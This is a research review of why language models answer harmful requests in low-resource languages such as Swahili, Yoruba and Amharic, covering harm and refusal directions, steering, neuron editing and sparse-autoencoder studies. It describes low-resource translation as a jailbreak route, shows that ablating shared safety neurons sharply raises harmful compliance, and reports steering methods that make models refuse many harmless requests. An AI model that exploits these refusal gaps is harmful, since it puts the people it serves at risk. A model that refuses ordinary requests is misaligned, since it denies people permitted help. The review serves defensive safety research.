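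Researchers would still need to establish that Apertus has no English-like stage. When Bayazit and colleagues followed two models through pretraining, their two methods of identifying the dominant internal language seldom agreed, least of all for Apertus. A cleaner test would scale up Harrasse and colleagues' design by pretraining two otherwise identical models, one on mostly English text and the other on no English, and giving both the same German safety training. A difference in how far refusal spread to Chinese would be evidence about English's role, provided both models understood German and Chinese equally well.

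## The view that refusal fails after the shared layers, when the answer is written

A model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. On this view, that is the usual reason models fail to refuse harmful requests outside English. The shared middle layers detect harm in every language the model has learned, but the later step of writing a refusal fails more often in languages other than English.

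The best argument for this view is that pretraining and safety training teach different things. Text in every language describes poisons, frauds and bombs as dangerous, so pretraining should teach a model to recognize harm in all of them. Models learn to refuse mostly from safety training, which developers do mainly in English. A model could therefore recognize harm in many languages but have learned to refuse in only a few. That would explain how harmfulness directions can be nearly parallel across languages while refusal rates differ so much. If so, developers could fix refusal without teaching the model what is harmful in each language.

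### Harm and refusal as separate signals

This view holds only if recognition and refusal are separate inside the model. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They recorded one vector at the end of the user's instruction and another at the end of the whole prompt, a few formatting tokens later, then looked at requests that the chat model had handled wrongly. At the end of the instruction, the vectors for harmful requests that the model answered were close to those for harmful requests it refused. At the end of the prompt, they were close to those for harmless requests it answered. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern. The vector at the end of the instruction therefore seems to encode whether the request is harmful, and the vector at the end of the prompt whether the model will refuse.

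In Llama 2, the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction measured at these positions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either one made the model refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues used another test to tell them apart. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and it had to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request about making a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

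The result for the refusal direction is the weaker of the two, because "No" is itself a word of refusal. The direction could have produced it even if the model now represented the cake as harmful. A reader of the researchers' summary on the online forum LessWrong also objected that saying "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction seems to work shallowly, by making the model produce words that mean refusal. Those words needn't be English, since a refusal direction measured in one language works in many others.

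Refusal can also disappear while the harmfulness signal remains. Some jailbreak prompts lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. Retraining a model to accept harmful instructions also barely changed its harmfulness signal. *HARC* (2026), which describes a fine-tuning method for coupling the two signals, likewise treats them as separable. Translating a request into Swahili might work like one of these jailbreaks, or it might weaken the harmfulness signal itself.

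### Readable harm, missing refusals

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested which of these happens in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They extended PolyRefuse, Wang and colleagues' set of translated prompts, to 23 languages and grouped these by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The ten languages with more than 1% counted as high-resource, the seven with 0.1% to 1% as medium-resource, and the six with less than 0.1% (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) as low-resource.

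On average, three models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones. Refusal fell between the highest and lowest tiers from 85.6% to 28.8% in Qwen2.5 7B, from 83.5% to 32.5% in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 94.5% to 70.3% in Gemma 2 9B. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, and a human check of 600 of them suggests it slightly overcounted refusals.

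The models refused only 9.9% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so they had not generally become erratic. There were some exceptions. In Yoruba, for example, Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones, so its refusals there depended very little on whether a request was harmful.

Aziz and colleagues computed a single harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages together. They measured it at the middle layer where ablating it reduced refusal most, which was layer 15 of 28 in Qwen. They then scored each low-resource prompt by its projection onto this direction and used the AUC to measure how well the scores separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. It was far above chance in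 every low-resource language and above 0.85 in most, including some in which the model rarely refused.

The scores themselves were lower, however. An invented example shows how a model can separate the two groups well and still fail to refuse:

| | Scores of harmful requests | Scores of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| English | 6, 8, 10 | 0, 1, 2 |
| Swahili | 3, 4, 6 | −1, 0, 2 |

Suppose the model refuses whenever the score exceeds 5, a threshold that suits English. It then refuses every harmful request in English but only one of the three in Swahili. Yet in all nine pairs of a harmful and a harmless Swahili request, the harmful one scores higher, so the AUC is 9/9 = 1, the same as in English. A threshold of 2.5 would separate the Swahili requests perfectly, and so would adding 2.5 to every Swahili score and keeping the threshold at 5. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores,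 so it doesn't show that the Swahili scores are too low for the English threshold.

In all three models, harmful prompts scored lower on average in the low-resource languages. Adding the harmfulness direction restored many refusals, but it took more of the direction in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Both results fit the example.

These cases fit the idea of a late failure less well, because the scores are already low in the middle layers. Part of the problem therefore arises before the model starts to write its answer. One could call this a failure to act on harm, because some information about harm is present, or a weak recognition of harm, because there is less of that information. The title that Aziz and colleagues chose rules out the second description, but they conclude only that a complete absence of harm information cannot explain many of the failures.

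Aziz and colleagues took their scores at the final token, where Zhao and colleagues found that a model's vectors reflect whether it will refuse more than whether the request is harmful. A low score there may therefore be partly an early sign that the model won't refuse, rather than the reason it doesn't.

### Recalibrating with a few examples

If low-resource prompts mainly need a different threshold, a few examples should be enough to set it. Aziz and colleagues built a repair on this idea that leaves the model's weights alone:

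1. They compute a harmfulness direction for each of the ten high-resource languages and use all ten to define a small space in which to describe each prompt.
2. They train a simple classifier in this space on high-resource prompts plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language, which also help to set the threshold.
3. While the model runs, they add the harmfulness direction at one middle layer if the classifier labels the prompt harmful, and ablate it if the label is harmless.

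They judged the repair by its selectivity, the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones, so a method that refuses everything scores zero. Across the six low-resource languages, harmful refusal rose from 43.9% to 67.2% and harmless refusal from 9.9% to 12.7%, which raised selectivity from 34.0 to 54.5 points. With the same data, two earlier steering methods, CAST and AdaSteer, reached 33.6 and 6.8 points, both lower than the unmodified models. AdaSteer made the models refuse more than half of all harmless requests. The repair hardly changed accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test.

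The 32 target-language examples per class mattered most for Llama. With high-resource data only, selectivity rose from 15.3 to 38.6 in Qwen and from 60.1 to 75.6 in Gemma, but fell from 26.6 to 19.0 in Llama. With those examples, Llama reached 41.5. An English-like threshold therefore carries over to new languages in some models but not in others.

The requests that the models still answered give more direct evidence about where refusal fails. In Gemma, the classifier had missed the harm in 94% of them. In Qwen, the classifier had labelled 68% of them harmful and the method had added the direction. In Amharic, the classifier flagged 83.6% of harmful requests, yet Qwen still answered 52.1% of all harmful requests after steering. A shifted threshold can't easily explain this, because steering should have moved the scores back up. Something later in the model may be failing to turn the signal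 into a refusal. However, Aziz and colleagues set the steering strength using high-resource prompts, and it may have been too weak for Amharic.

The pattern was similar on IndoSafety, a set of harmful prompts in Indonesian and related languages that native speakers wrote or edited. The classifier missed only about 5% of these. Refusal rose from 6% to 68% in Qwen and from 16% to 60% in Llama, but the classifier had correctly labeled most of the prompts that the models still failed to refuse. These failures were more common among prompts about specifically Indonesian sensitivities, such as religious and ethnic tensions. Language may not be the cause, since the developers may never have trained the models to refuse such requests in English either.

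### From a shared signal to a written refusal

Kompella and Mahajan make the fullest case for a late failure in their study of Sarvam-30B. They used 100 harmful prompts, each paired with a similar but benign one, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. Sarvam-30B has 19 layers, numbered 0 to 18. All but the first are mixture-of-experts layers, which contain 128 small networks, or experts, and send each token through only six of them. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

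They first trained a classifier to identify the language of the prompt from the vector at each layer. It was right 99.6% of the time at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18. This suggests that the middle layers carry much less information about language than the layers on either side, though 40% is still well above the 17% expected from guessing. The harmfulness directions of English and the Indian languages were also nearly parallel at layer 11, as one would expect if the model recognizes harm in shared middle layers.

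Kompella and Mahajan computed a refusal direction as the difference between the model's vectors when it refused and when it complied, at the point in the output where it does one or the other. This difference was small in the early layers and largest at layer 18. Its cosine similarity to the harmfulness direction never exceeded 0.10. They conclude that the model detects harm in the middle layers and writes the refusal later, in a separate direction.

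The near-right angle is not very surprising, because almost any two unrelated differences would look nearly orthogonal in a space with so many dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, for example, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. The harmfulness direction also comes from the prompt, while the refusal change comes from the output, where the vectors differ for many other reasons. The result agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that harm and refusal are separate signals, but it doesn't show that the link between them breaks in Hindi.

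The choice of experts gives better evidence of a late difference between languages. At each layer, Kompella and Mahajan found the ten experts whose use correlated most strongly with harmful prompts, then compared each Indian language's set with the English one, using the same overlap measure as Upadhyaya and Sikdar. The average overlap was 0.43 at layer 11, or about six shared experts out of ten, and 0.03 at layer 18, about what random sets would produce. So by the last layer, the experts most associated with harmful prompts in Hindi are almost entirely different from those in English. This might be why a refusal learned in English fails to appear in Hindi, but the evidence is only correlational. Different experts can perform the same function, and nobody has tested whether sending Hindi prompts through the English experts restores refusal. Upadhyaya and Sikdar also found that safety features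 are concentrated in the late layers of three other models.

English is still prominent in Sarvam-30B. The logit lens shows English safety words by layer 9, and the model wrote 90% to 95% of its reasoning in the basic Latin character set while answering in Indian languages. Romanized Hindi would also count towards that figure, but Kompella and Mahajan describe the reasoning as English. If so, the model may be making its decision in written English before it begins the Hindi answer. The gap could arise when the model reasons in English about a Hindi request, or when it moves from that reasoning to a Hindi answer. These results therefore don't exclude the English view, and they may not apply to models that answer without reasoning first.

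### Where steering works in Sarvam-30B, and what it costs

Kompella and Mahajan then tried to make the model refuse harmful requests that it had answered. Adding the harmfulness direction at layer 10 for a single pass through the model raised the probability of refusal words at that layer, but the effect had vanished by the output. When they added it again for every token the model wrote, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only 4% of benign ones. A random direction of the same length produced refusals 13% of the time. They conclude that refusal builds up as the model writes and isn't fixed in one pass.

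In a sweep across layers, steering restored refusal in 87% of cases at layer 5, 93% at layer 8 and 80% at layer 10, but only 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. Whether the model refuses or complies seems to be determined at around layers 11 and 12. The success at layer 8 is evidence against the idea that the late layers are at fault, because it shows that they can evidently produce refusals for Indian-language prompts when the harm signal is strong enough. The harmfulness direction was also longer in English, at 37.4 compared with 22 to 25 in the Indian languages, which means that harmful and harmless prompts lay further apart in English. On Kompella and Mahajan's own figures, weaker detection seems to contribute to the safety gap, although they say that the gap is "not a detection failure".

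They also looked for the components that write the refusal. In the last layer, the experts raised the score of refusal words and the attention heads lowered it by nearly as much. This suggested several repairs. To measure the cost of each, they used perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text:

| Intervention | Answered harmful requests that became refusals | Perplexity compared with the original |
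|---|---|---|
| Add the harmfulness direction at layer 10, at every step | 65% | not measured |
| Halve the last layer's attention output | 54% | 1.09 times |
| Cut that output to a quarter | 37% | 1.92 times |
| Double the output of the last layer's experts | 50% (six prompts) | 2.16 times |
| Triple the last layer's shared expert, which every token uses | 0% | 23.7 times |
| Edit eight selected attention heads | 3% | 1.01 times |
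| Ablate four selected attention heads | 0% | 0.94 times |

Halving the attention output, the first late repair in the table, is fairly effective and caused only one refusal among 35 benign prompts. It removes something that holds refusal back. Amplifying the experts damaged the text, and the 50% in the table consists of degraded output rather than clean refusals. Editing individual heads did nothing, since the model already refused 3% of the requests without any intervention. The researchers measured recovery on different sets of prompts, so small differences between the rows mean little. They also measured perplexity on WikiText, which is English, so it is unknown how much the repairs harm the quality of the model's Hindi.

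The success of the attention repair shows that late components affect whether the model refuses. But Kompella and Mahajan don't report whether the attention heads suppress refusal more strongly in Hindi than in English. Without that comparison, the repair doesn't show where the difference in refusal between the two languages arises.

Part of the pattern recurred in Qwen3-30B-A3B, another mixture-of-experts model, which answered 28% of harmful prompts in the Indian languages and 7% in English. It also has attention heads that oppose refusal and a late layer of experts that promotes it, and the overlap between experts again fell to chance by the output. Damping the attention barely raised perplexity. Amplifying the experts raised refusal by 24 points, to 59%, but stronger settings broke the model. Kompella and Mahajan ran this model without written reasoning, so they couldn't check whether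 its refusal builds up as it writes.

### The case that models fail to recognize harm

The main rival explanation is that a model represents harm too poorly in weaker languages for any later step to act on it. Wang and colleagues argue for this using silhouette scores, which compare how close each prompt is to its own group, harmful or harmless, and to the other group. A score near 1 means the two groups form distinct clusters, and a score near 0 means they overlap. English had the highest score in all three models they tested.

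The scores for Yoruba are awkward for this explanation:

| Model | English separation | German separation | Yoruba separation | Compliance in German | Compliance in Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 3.5% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 13.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 1.4% | 56.6% |

Llama and Qwen separate harmful from harmless prompts better in Yoruba than in German, yet they answer far more harmful requests in Yoruba. Gemma has the lowest Yoruba separation score of the three models and also answers the fewest harmful requests in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba prompts are tightly clustered, which raises the score even though they lie close to the harmless ones. A downward shift of the kind that Aziz and colleagues found would also explain this pattern. Under either explanation, the separation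 score alone doesn't predict refusal.

In *The Hidden Space of Safety*, Verma and Bharadwaj (2025) compared how models represent toxic and non-toxic sentences in English, Hindi, Chinese and German before and after training to follow human preferences. In a two-dimensional summary of Llama 2's vectors, the share of variation that lay between toxic and non-toxic sentences rose from 0.8% to 61.2% in English, but by only about 27 points in German, 20 in Hindi and 10 in Chinese. This is good evidence that preference training reshapes the model's vectors most in English.

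Verma and Bharadwaj's result is weaker evidence about recognition in the shared layers, because they took their vectors from the last layer. A model that recognized toxicity equally well in every language but lost the signal before the output would give the same result. A model may also treat an insult differently from a request for help with a crime. Verma and Bharadwaj acknowledge that they tested no low-resource language, so their results can't show why refusal fails in Yoruba or Amharic. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* (2026) does attribute failures in low-resource languages to poor separation of harmful and harmless prompts.

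### Harmless prompts that sound harmful

The dispute depends partly on what researchers use as harmless prompts. PolyRefuse takes them from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions that differ from requests for bombs or malware in topic, wording and length. A model could therefore separate the two groups without representing harm. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026), a direct reply to Aziz and colleagues, repeated the test with harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

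In the invented Swahili example, the harmful requests scored 3, 4 and 6. Suppose three harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill weeds, score 2, 3.5 and 5. The harmful request then scores higher in only six of the nine pairs, so the AUC falls from 1 to 0.67, and no threshold separates the two groups.

Balani and Panda trained a classifier on English prompts and applied it to nine other languages. With ordinary instructions as the harmless prompts, its AUC in Qwen2.5 7B was between 0.98 and 1.00 in every language. With prompts from XSTest, a benchmark for unnecessary refusals, it remained at 0.99 in French and 0.93 in Hindi but fell to 0.79 in Telugu and Swahili and 0.56 in Amharic. Aya Expanse 8B showed much the same pattern. (Balani and Panda describe all 450 XSTest prompts as safe. This is probably a slip, since the benchmark contains 200 unsafe ones, the number they use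 as harmful.)

Poor translation can't fully explain the drop in AUC. Balani and Panda translated each prompt back into English and compared it with the original. The Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese translations scored about the same, but the AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu, 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese. Amharic had by far the worst translations, so its result is the least certain. The AUC also tended to fall further in languages that the tokenizer splits into many pieces, which would suggest a problem in the early layers. Hindi is an exception, because Qwen's tokenizer splits it about as finely as Amharic but its AUC fell by only 0.07.

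Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harm itself degrades in low-resource languages. Their test can't quite establish this, because they trained the classifier only on English. For the XSTest prompts in Qwen, they used layer 23 of 28, where the classifier worked best in English. Vectors that late in the network may already be specific to each language, so a classifier trained on English could fail there even if the model still represents harm in Swahili in some other form. Like Aziz and colleagues, they read the vectors at the end of the prompt, where they may reflect refusal more than harm.

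Ifebi and colleagues avoid the first of these problems by training a separate classifier for each language. They made their harmless prompts by replacing the harmful phrases in each harmful prompt with benign ones, so length and sentence structure stayed the same. In their middle-to-low tier, which includes Hindi and Swahili, these classifiers reached an AUC of at least 0.85. In Yoruba and Zulu they approached chance in the late layers. The tests use different prompts and classifiers, which accounts for much of their apparent disagreement:

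| Study | Harmless prompts | Source of the classifier or direction | AUC in low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aziz and colleagues | ordinary instructions | ten high-resource languages | far above 0.5 |
| Balani and Panda | ordinary instructions | English | 0.98–1.00 in Qwen |
| Balani and Panda | prompts that sound dangerous | English | 0.56–0.79 in Qwen |
| Ifebi and colleagues | edited copies of the harmful prompts | each language itself | at least 0.85 in Swahili, near 0.5 in late layers in Yoruba and Zulu |

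Classifiers trained in the same language can succeed just by learning Swahili words for weapons or poison, because the paired prompts differ only in the harmful phrase. The high scores from early layers onward suggest that some did. This shortcut works less well on XSTest, where alarming words appear in both safe and unsafe prompts.

### How far each account reaches

For languages in the middle of the range, the evidence favours the view that the model detects harm but responds to it too weakly. Swahili is the clearest case. Ifebi and colleagues' classifiers could detect harm in Swahili prompts, yet Qwen answered 96% of harmful Swahili requests and Aya 95%. Harmful and harmless Swahili prompts hardly differed along the English refusal direction. Ifebi and colleagues call this subthreshold activation, and it is essentially what the low-scoring Swahili row in the invented example illustrates.

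Most failures were mixed, with both the harm signal and the refusal signal too weak. A purely late failure would show a strong harm signal with refusal suppressed anyway, and that pattern did not appear. The classification depends on the choice of cut-off, and Qwen's answers to Amharic requests after steering look more like a late failure. Still, the harm signal was already weak in the middle layers in most of the cases examined so far.

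In the least-resourced languages, recognition of harm fails too. In Yoruba and Zulu, even a classifier trained on the language had trouble detecting harm in the late layers. In Guaraní, harmful and harmless prompts overlapped at every layer in all three models. When a model represents harmful and harmless prompts alike, a better threshold can't separate them, and strengthening the signal would mostly add refusals of harmless requests. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that fixing refusal in these languages requires improving how the models represent harm.

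Even there, poor recognition doesn't fully explain the failure to refuse. The harmful prompts in PolyRefuse are blatant, and a crude signal would be enough to refuse them, though it would also cause some refusals of harmless questions. Aziz and colleagues found such a signal in Amharic. Their recalibrated method raised Qwen's refusal of harmful Amharic requests from 4.4% to 32.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 5.4% to 10.4%. So Qwen had some information about harm in Amharic that it wasn't using to refuse, but after recalibration it still answered about two-thirds of the harmful requests.

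## Whether safety repairs act before, within or after the shared layers

Several repairs have reduced compliance in weaker languages much further than recalibration with a few examples did, in some cases by changing less than 1% of a model's parameters. These repairs might show where refusal goes wrong. If a repair worked only in the shared middle layers, for example, that would suggest that models recognize harm there in every language. But few researchers have measured which layers of their models are shared. More often they look for individual neurons that several languages share, and a shared neuron can be in any layer, including the last.

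### Translating the request first

A repair can act before the shared layers by translating each request into English before the model receives it. If the request is in Yoruba, the model answers or refuses the English version, and the translator turns the reply back into Yoruba. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, describe translating first as a widely used strategy. They object that translation can alter or lose the harmful intent of a request, that its errors carry over into the answer, and that it adds computation. They don't measure these losses, and neither they nor the developers of the main rival repairs compare their methods with translation. It is therefore unclear whether the more elaborate methods do better than a good translator.

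Translation probably loses the most meaning in the languages where it is most needed. A gain from translation would also be weak evidence of where refusal is located, because the model would read, process and answer the request in English, and all three views predict that it would refuse. Having the model itself translate the request would be more informative. If it translates a harmful Yoruba request correctly and refuses the translation, but still answers the original, it can understand the Yoruba words, and the fault is more likely to be in how it connects their meaning to refusal.

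### Reading harm where languages converge

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, measured the shared band before choosing where to act. They gave models the same requests in several languages and computed two silhouette scores at each layer. One score measures how tightly the vectors cluster by request, and the other how tightly they cluster by language. They defined the

semantic bottleneck = layer with the largest (score by request − score by language)

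This was layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B. In all seven models listed, it was between 44% and 68% of the way through the network.

To repair the model, Yang and colleagues first train a small classifier to label the vector at the bottleneck layer as malicious or benign, without changing the model. They then train the model to write its answer given the classifier's score, using KTO, a method that learns from answers labelled desirable or undesirable. Both steps use only English, Chinese and Korean data. The tests cover ten languages, of which they count Bengali, Swahili and Javanese as low-resource.

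On MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful prompts, the repair reduced Qwen2.5 7B's compliance in Swahili from 56% to 13%. Ordinary KTO training left it at 57% but eliminated compliance in English and Chinese. In Llama, compliance in Swahili fell from 46% to 8% with the classifier and to 19% without it. The classifier's score therefore helped refusal spread to a language for which the model had received no safety data.

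Yang and colleagues also tried the classifier at other depths in Llama, and compliance rose as they moved it from the bottleneck towards either end of the network. Averaged over ten languages and two test sets, compliance was 2.8% with the classifier at the bottleneck and 8.0% with it at the last layer. Ordinary KTO training, which uses no classifier, reached 4.4%, so training with the classifier at the last layer was less effective than training without one.

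This is good evidence that harmful content is easiest to detect across languages in the middle layers. It is weaker evidence that the model's own refusals are determined there, because the classifier is an added component and the second step trains the whole model. The result also doesn't show whether representations in the middle layers are English-like or language-neutral, since English was one of the training languages.

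The repair depends on the earlier layers representing the meaning of a request. In the Qwen2.5 family, the classifier was better at recognizing harmful Swahili requests in models that scored higher on a general-knowledge test in Swahili. The repair also works less well when the harm is implicit. It reduced compliance from 29% to 3% on prompts whose emojis closely matched the words they replaced, but only from 33% to 11% when the model had to infer the meaning. On the prompts that required inference, compliance was 4% with ORPO, another training method, which does not read the middle layers.

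### Neurons that several languages share

Three studies with some authors in common look for much smaller targets. Each finds neurons associated with refusal in individual languages, identifies those that the languages share, and suppresses them to see whether refusal disappears. The researchers then target these neurons, or the larger English set that contains them, in safety training.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, searched the attention part of each layer by switching neurons off and measuring how much the model's output vector changed. In each layer they took the 3% of neurons with the largest effect on jailbreak prompts and discarded any that were also in the top 3% on ordinary prompts. They then kept only the neurons that a language shared with English, fewer than 0.3% of the total. They took the idea of an English anchor from Schut and colleagues and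 did not test another language in that role.

When Zhang and colleagues switched off each language's full set of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, average compliance on AdvBench-x, a set of translated harmful instructions, rose from 30% to 67%. Switching off only the neurons shared with English raised it from 34% to 41% in the other languages. They describe the two effects as comparable, but the second increase is less than a fifth the size of the first, and in Qwen3-8B it is a little over a third. The averages cover slightly different languages, but the gap is too wide to support their claim that refusal depends mainly on the neurons shared with English.

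Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Kernel*, found much more sharing in a different part of the model. They looked at the outputs of the feed-forward networks, which process each token position separately, and treated every number in an output vector as a neuron. For each of six languages, they scored the neurons by comparing their average activation on harmful and safe prompts:

score = *z*(difference / spread) + *z*(difference)

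Here *z* puts scores from the same part of the network on a common scale, and the spread is the variation within the two groups of prompts. They kept the 5,000 highest-scoring neurons in each language. The "safety kernel" is the set of neurons that appear on all six languages' lists, so English has no special role in the definition. It makes up 0.12% of the neurons they examined in Qwen3-8B and 0.15% in Llama.

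Setting the kernel to zero raised average compliance on MultiJail from 16% to 69% in Qwen and from 27% to 72% in Llama. These increases were almost 90% of those from suppressing each language's full list. Suppressing the same number of random neurons changed compliance by less than 3 percentage points. Xie and colleagues also recorded the kernel's average activation while the models refused in English and Chinese, then added four times that activation while the models answered in other languages. Compliance fell from 20% to 12% in Qwen, but only from 36% to 31% in Llama.

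They obtained larger gains by training on refusals in several languages while allowing changes only in the kernel's outputs. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone. Their controls in Llama show what this restriction achieves:

| Outputs that training could change | Share of neurons | Compliance on MultiJail | Score on multilingual math |
|---|---|---|---|
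| None (original model) | – | 26.5% | 47.0% |
| All | 100% | 4.7% | 38.1% |
| Any of the six languages' lists | 0.92% | 4.9% | 46.2% |
| Safety kernel | 0.15% | 5.3% | 46.1% |
| English neurons, same number | 0.15% | 6.8% | 43.9% |

The kernel's main advantage is preserving mathematical ability. It made the model slightly less safe than unrestricted training did. It did better than the English neurons, as one would expect if the useful signal belongs to no single language, but compliance differed by only 1.5 points here and 0.8 in Qwen.

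In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) connected feed-forward neurons in neighboring layers into "pathways". They linked two neurons if the pair was active together more consistently on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, or if changing the first had an unusually large effect on the second. They counted a pathway as shared if it appeared in both English and another language.

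Suppressing the shared pathways raised compliance on AdvBench-x from 31% to 53% in Llama and from 33% to 92% in Qwen3-8B. Suppressing all of a language's pathways, including the shared ones, raised it to only 83% in Qwen. The effects of individual neurons evidently aren't additive, so one can't calculate how much of refusal is shared by comparing the two results.

Miao and colleagues then trained only the parameters on the English pathways, between 0.46% and 0.71% of the total, using refusals translated into other languages. In Llama, compliance on AdvBench-x fell from 49% to 1.4% in Swahili and from 40% to 2.1% in Bengali. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics barely changed.

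None of these three studies compares its neurons with a measured band of shared layers. Miao and colleagues report that the shared pathways became more active after training, especially in the middle layers. Zhang and colleagues found that their shared neurons spread across many layers after training. These repairs therefore act on components that languages share, but there is little evidence that they act mainly within the shared middle layers.

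The three methods are also hard to rank. Zhang and colleagues report that their repaired Llama answered 6.0% of MultiJail's harmful Bengali requests, but both later papers give 10.0% for the same method. With the original figure, Zhang and colleagues' method would have a lower average rate of harmful answers than either later method across the four languages that all three papers report.

### Moving activations towards English

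Liang and colleagues' own repair assumes an English anchor and requires no training run. They first find feed-forward neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts. They then calculate a change Δ to these neurons' weights that makes harmful prompts in a weaker language activate them as English ones do. It minimizes

‖*X*Δ − *D*‖² + γ‖*S*Δ‖² + λ‖Δ‖²

*X* contains the neurons' inputs on harmful prompts in the weaker language, and *D* is the gap between their current activations and the English ones. *S* contains their inputs on harmless prompts. The first term closes the gap, the second keeps behavior on harmless prompts the same, and the third keeps the change small. Liang and colleagues also require Δ to have low rank, which limits the change to a few independent patterns.

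With one neuron and a single input number, the solution is

Δ = *xd* / (*x*² + γ*s*² + λ)

Suppose the harmful input *x* is 2, the gap *d* is 3, γ is 1 and λ is close to zero. If harmless prompts give an input *s* of 0, then Δ is 1.5, which closes the whole gap. If *s* is also 2, Δ falls to 0.75, and the edit closes only half the gap and shifts the harmless prompts as far as the harmful ones. The method therefore depends on the model already representing the two kinds of prompt differently, which it often does not do in the least-resourced languages.

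On 313 harmful prompts, the edit reduced Qwen2.5 7B's harmful answers from 98 to 60 in Bengali and from 39 to 9 in Japanese. Scores for mathematics and general knowledge changed little. In Hebrew, harmful answers fell by half in Qwen but rose slightly in both Llama models tested, from 39 to 46 in the larger one. Safety training with *MPO* (2025) alone reduced Qwen's harmful answers in Bengali to 25, and combining it with the edit reduced them to 11.

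*MPO* trains a model so that the reward gap between safe and unsafe answers in other languages matches the gap in the dominant language. It doesn't target any part of the network. Consistency training, which Bu and colleagues proposed in 2026, also works on the model's behavior, by penalizing inconsistency between languages.

Other methods make different assumptions about how much languages share. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* describes applying the English refusal direction to the residual stream when a model answers in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala or Hausa. In *Soteria*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues instead adjust a separate set of heads for each language, choosing those most responsible for harmful answers in that language.

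### Late safety features and the language of the answer

Upadhyaya and Sikdar measured both where safety features are strongest and where languages share them. Their sparse autoencoders rewrite a residual-stream vector *x* as a combination of learned features:

features = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ)

reconstructed *x* = *W*_d × features + *b*_d

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training makes the reconstruction as accurate as possible while keeping only a few features active, about 64 at a time in the autoencoders for Llama and Qwen. Each feature adds a fixed direction to the reconstruction, scaled by its activation. Researchers can therefore raise or lower a feature's activation and convert the result back into a vector the model can use.

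They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B in English, Chinese, German, Arabic, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Russian and Hindi. The prompts came from a set of 7,745 potentially harmful questions about technology. At the last token of each prompt, they looked for features that predicted a harmful answer, a harmless answer, or the language of the prompt, and kept the best five of each kind at every layer.

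In Qwen and Gemma, the safety features predicted the answer best in the last third of the layers for all eight languages. The same was true of Llama, except that harm features in English and harmless features in German and Vietnamese predicted it best in the middle third. Sharing between languages peaked in the middle layers of Llama and Gemma but in the late layers of Qwen.

The late peak doesn't show that models recognize harm late, because Upadhyaya and Sikdar selected features that predict the model's answer, and information about the answer should become clearer as the model gets closer to writing it. They also kept five features at every layer, even where none predicted the answer well, so some of the features shared in the middle layers may represent the question's topic instead of its harmfulness.

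The isolation of English in these late layers seems to conflict with Liang and colleagues' results, in which English safety neurons overlapped relatively strongly with those of several other languages. But Liang and colleagues looked for neurons that distinguish harmful from harmless prompts, not harmful from harmless answers. A model might recognize harm similarly in English and Chinese, while what leads it to refuse differs between the two languages. The autoencoders could also contribute to this isolation. Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual steering by design*, note that most sparse autoencoders are trained only on English. Such an autoencoder might have finer features for English than for other languages, making the others look more alike.

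Upadhyaya and Sikdar then tested whether changing safety features also changes the language of the answer. They compared the directions of safety features with those of language features, and called the two entangled when the directions were similar. In one experiment they removed the five harm features for Hindi at the layer where these were strongest. In another, at layer 19, they removed the harmless features for Vietnamese and replaced its harm features with Chinese ones. They made each change during the first 100 tokens of the answer. In the table, similarity is between harm and language features in the Hindi rows, and between Vietnamese and Chinese safety features in the others:

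| Change | Model | Similarity | Harmful answers | Fully fluent answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove Hindi harm features | Llama | 0.52 | 27% → 8% | 76% |
| Remove Hindi harm features | Qwen | 0.54 | 51% → 20% | 79% |
| Remove Hindi harm features | Gemma | 0.04 | 11% → 8% | 95% |
| Replace Vietnamese features | Llama | 0.03 | 26% → 20% | 98% |
| Replace Vietnamese features | Gemma | 0.22 | 10% → 8% | 90% |
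| Replace Vietnamese features | Qwen | 0.81 | 20% → 16% | 64% |

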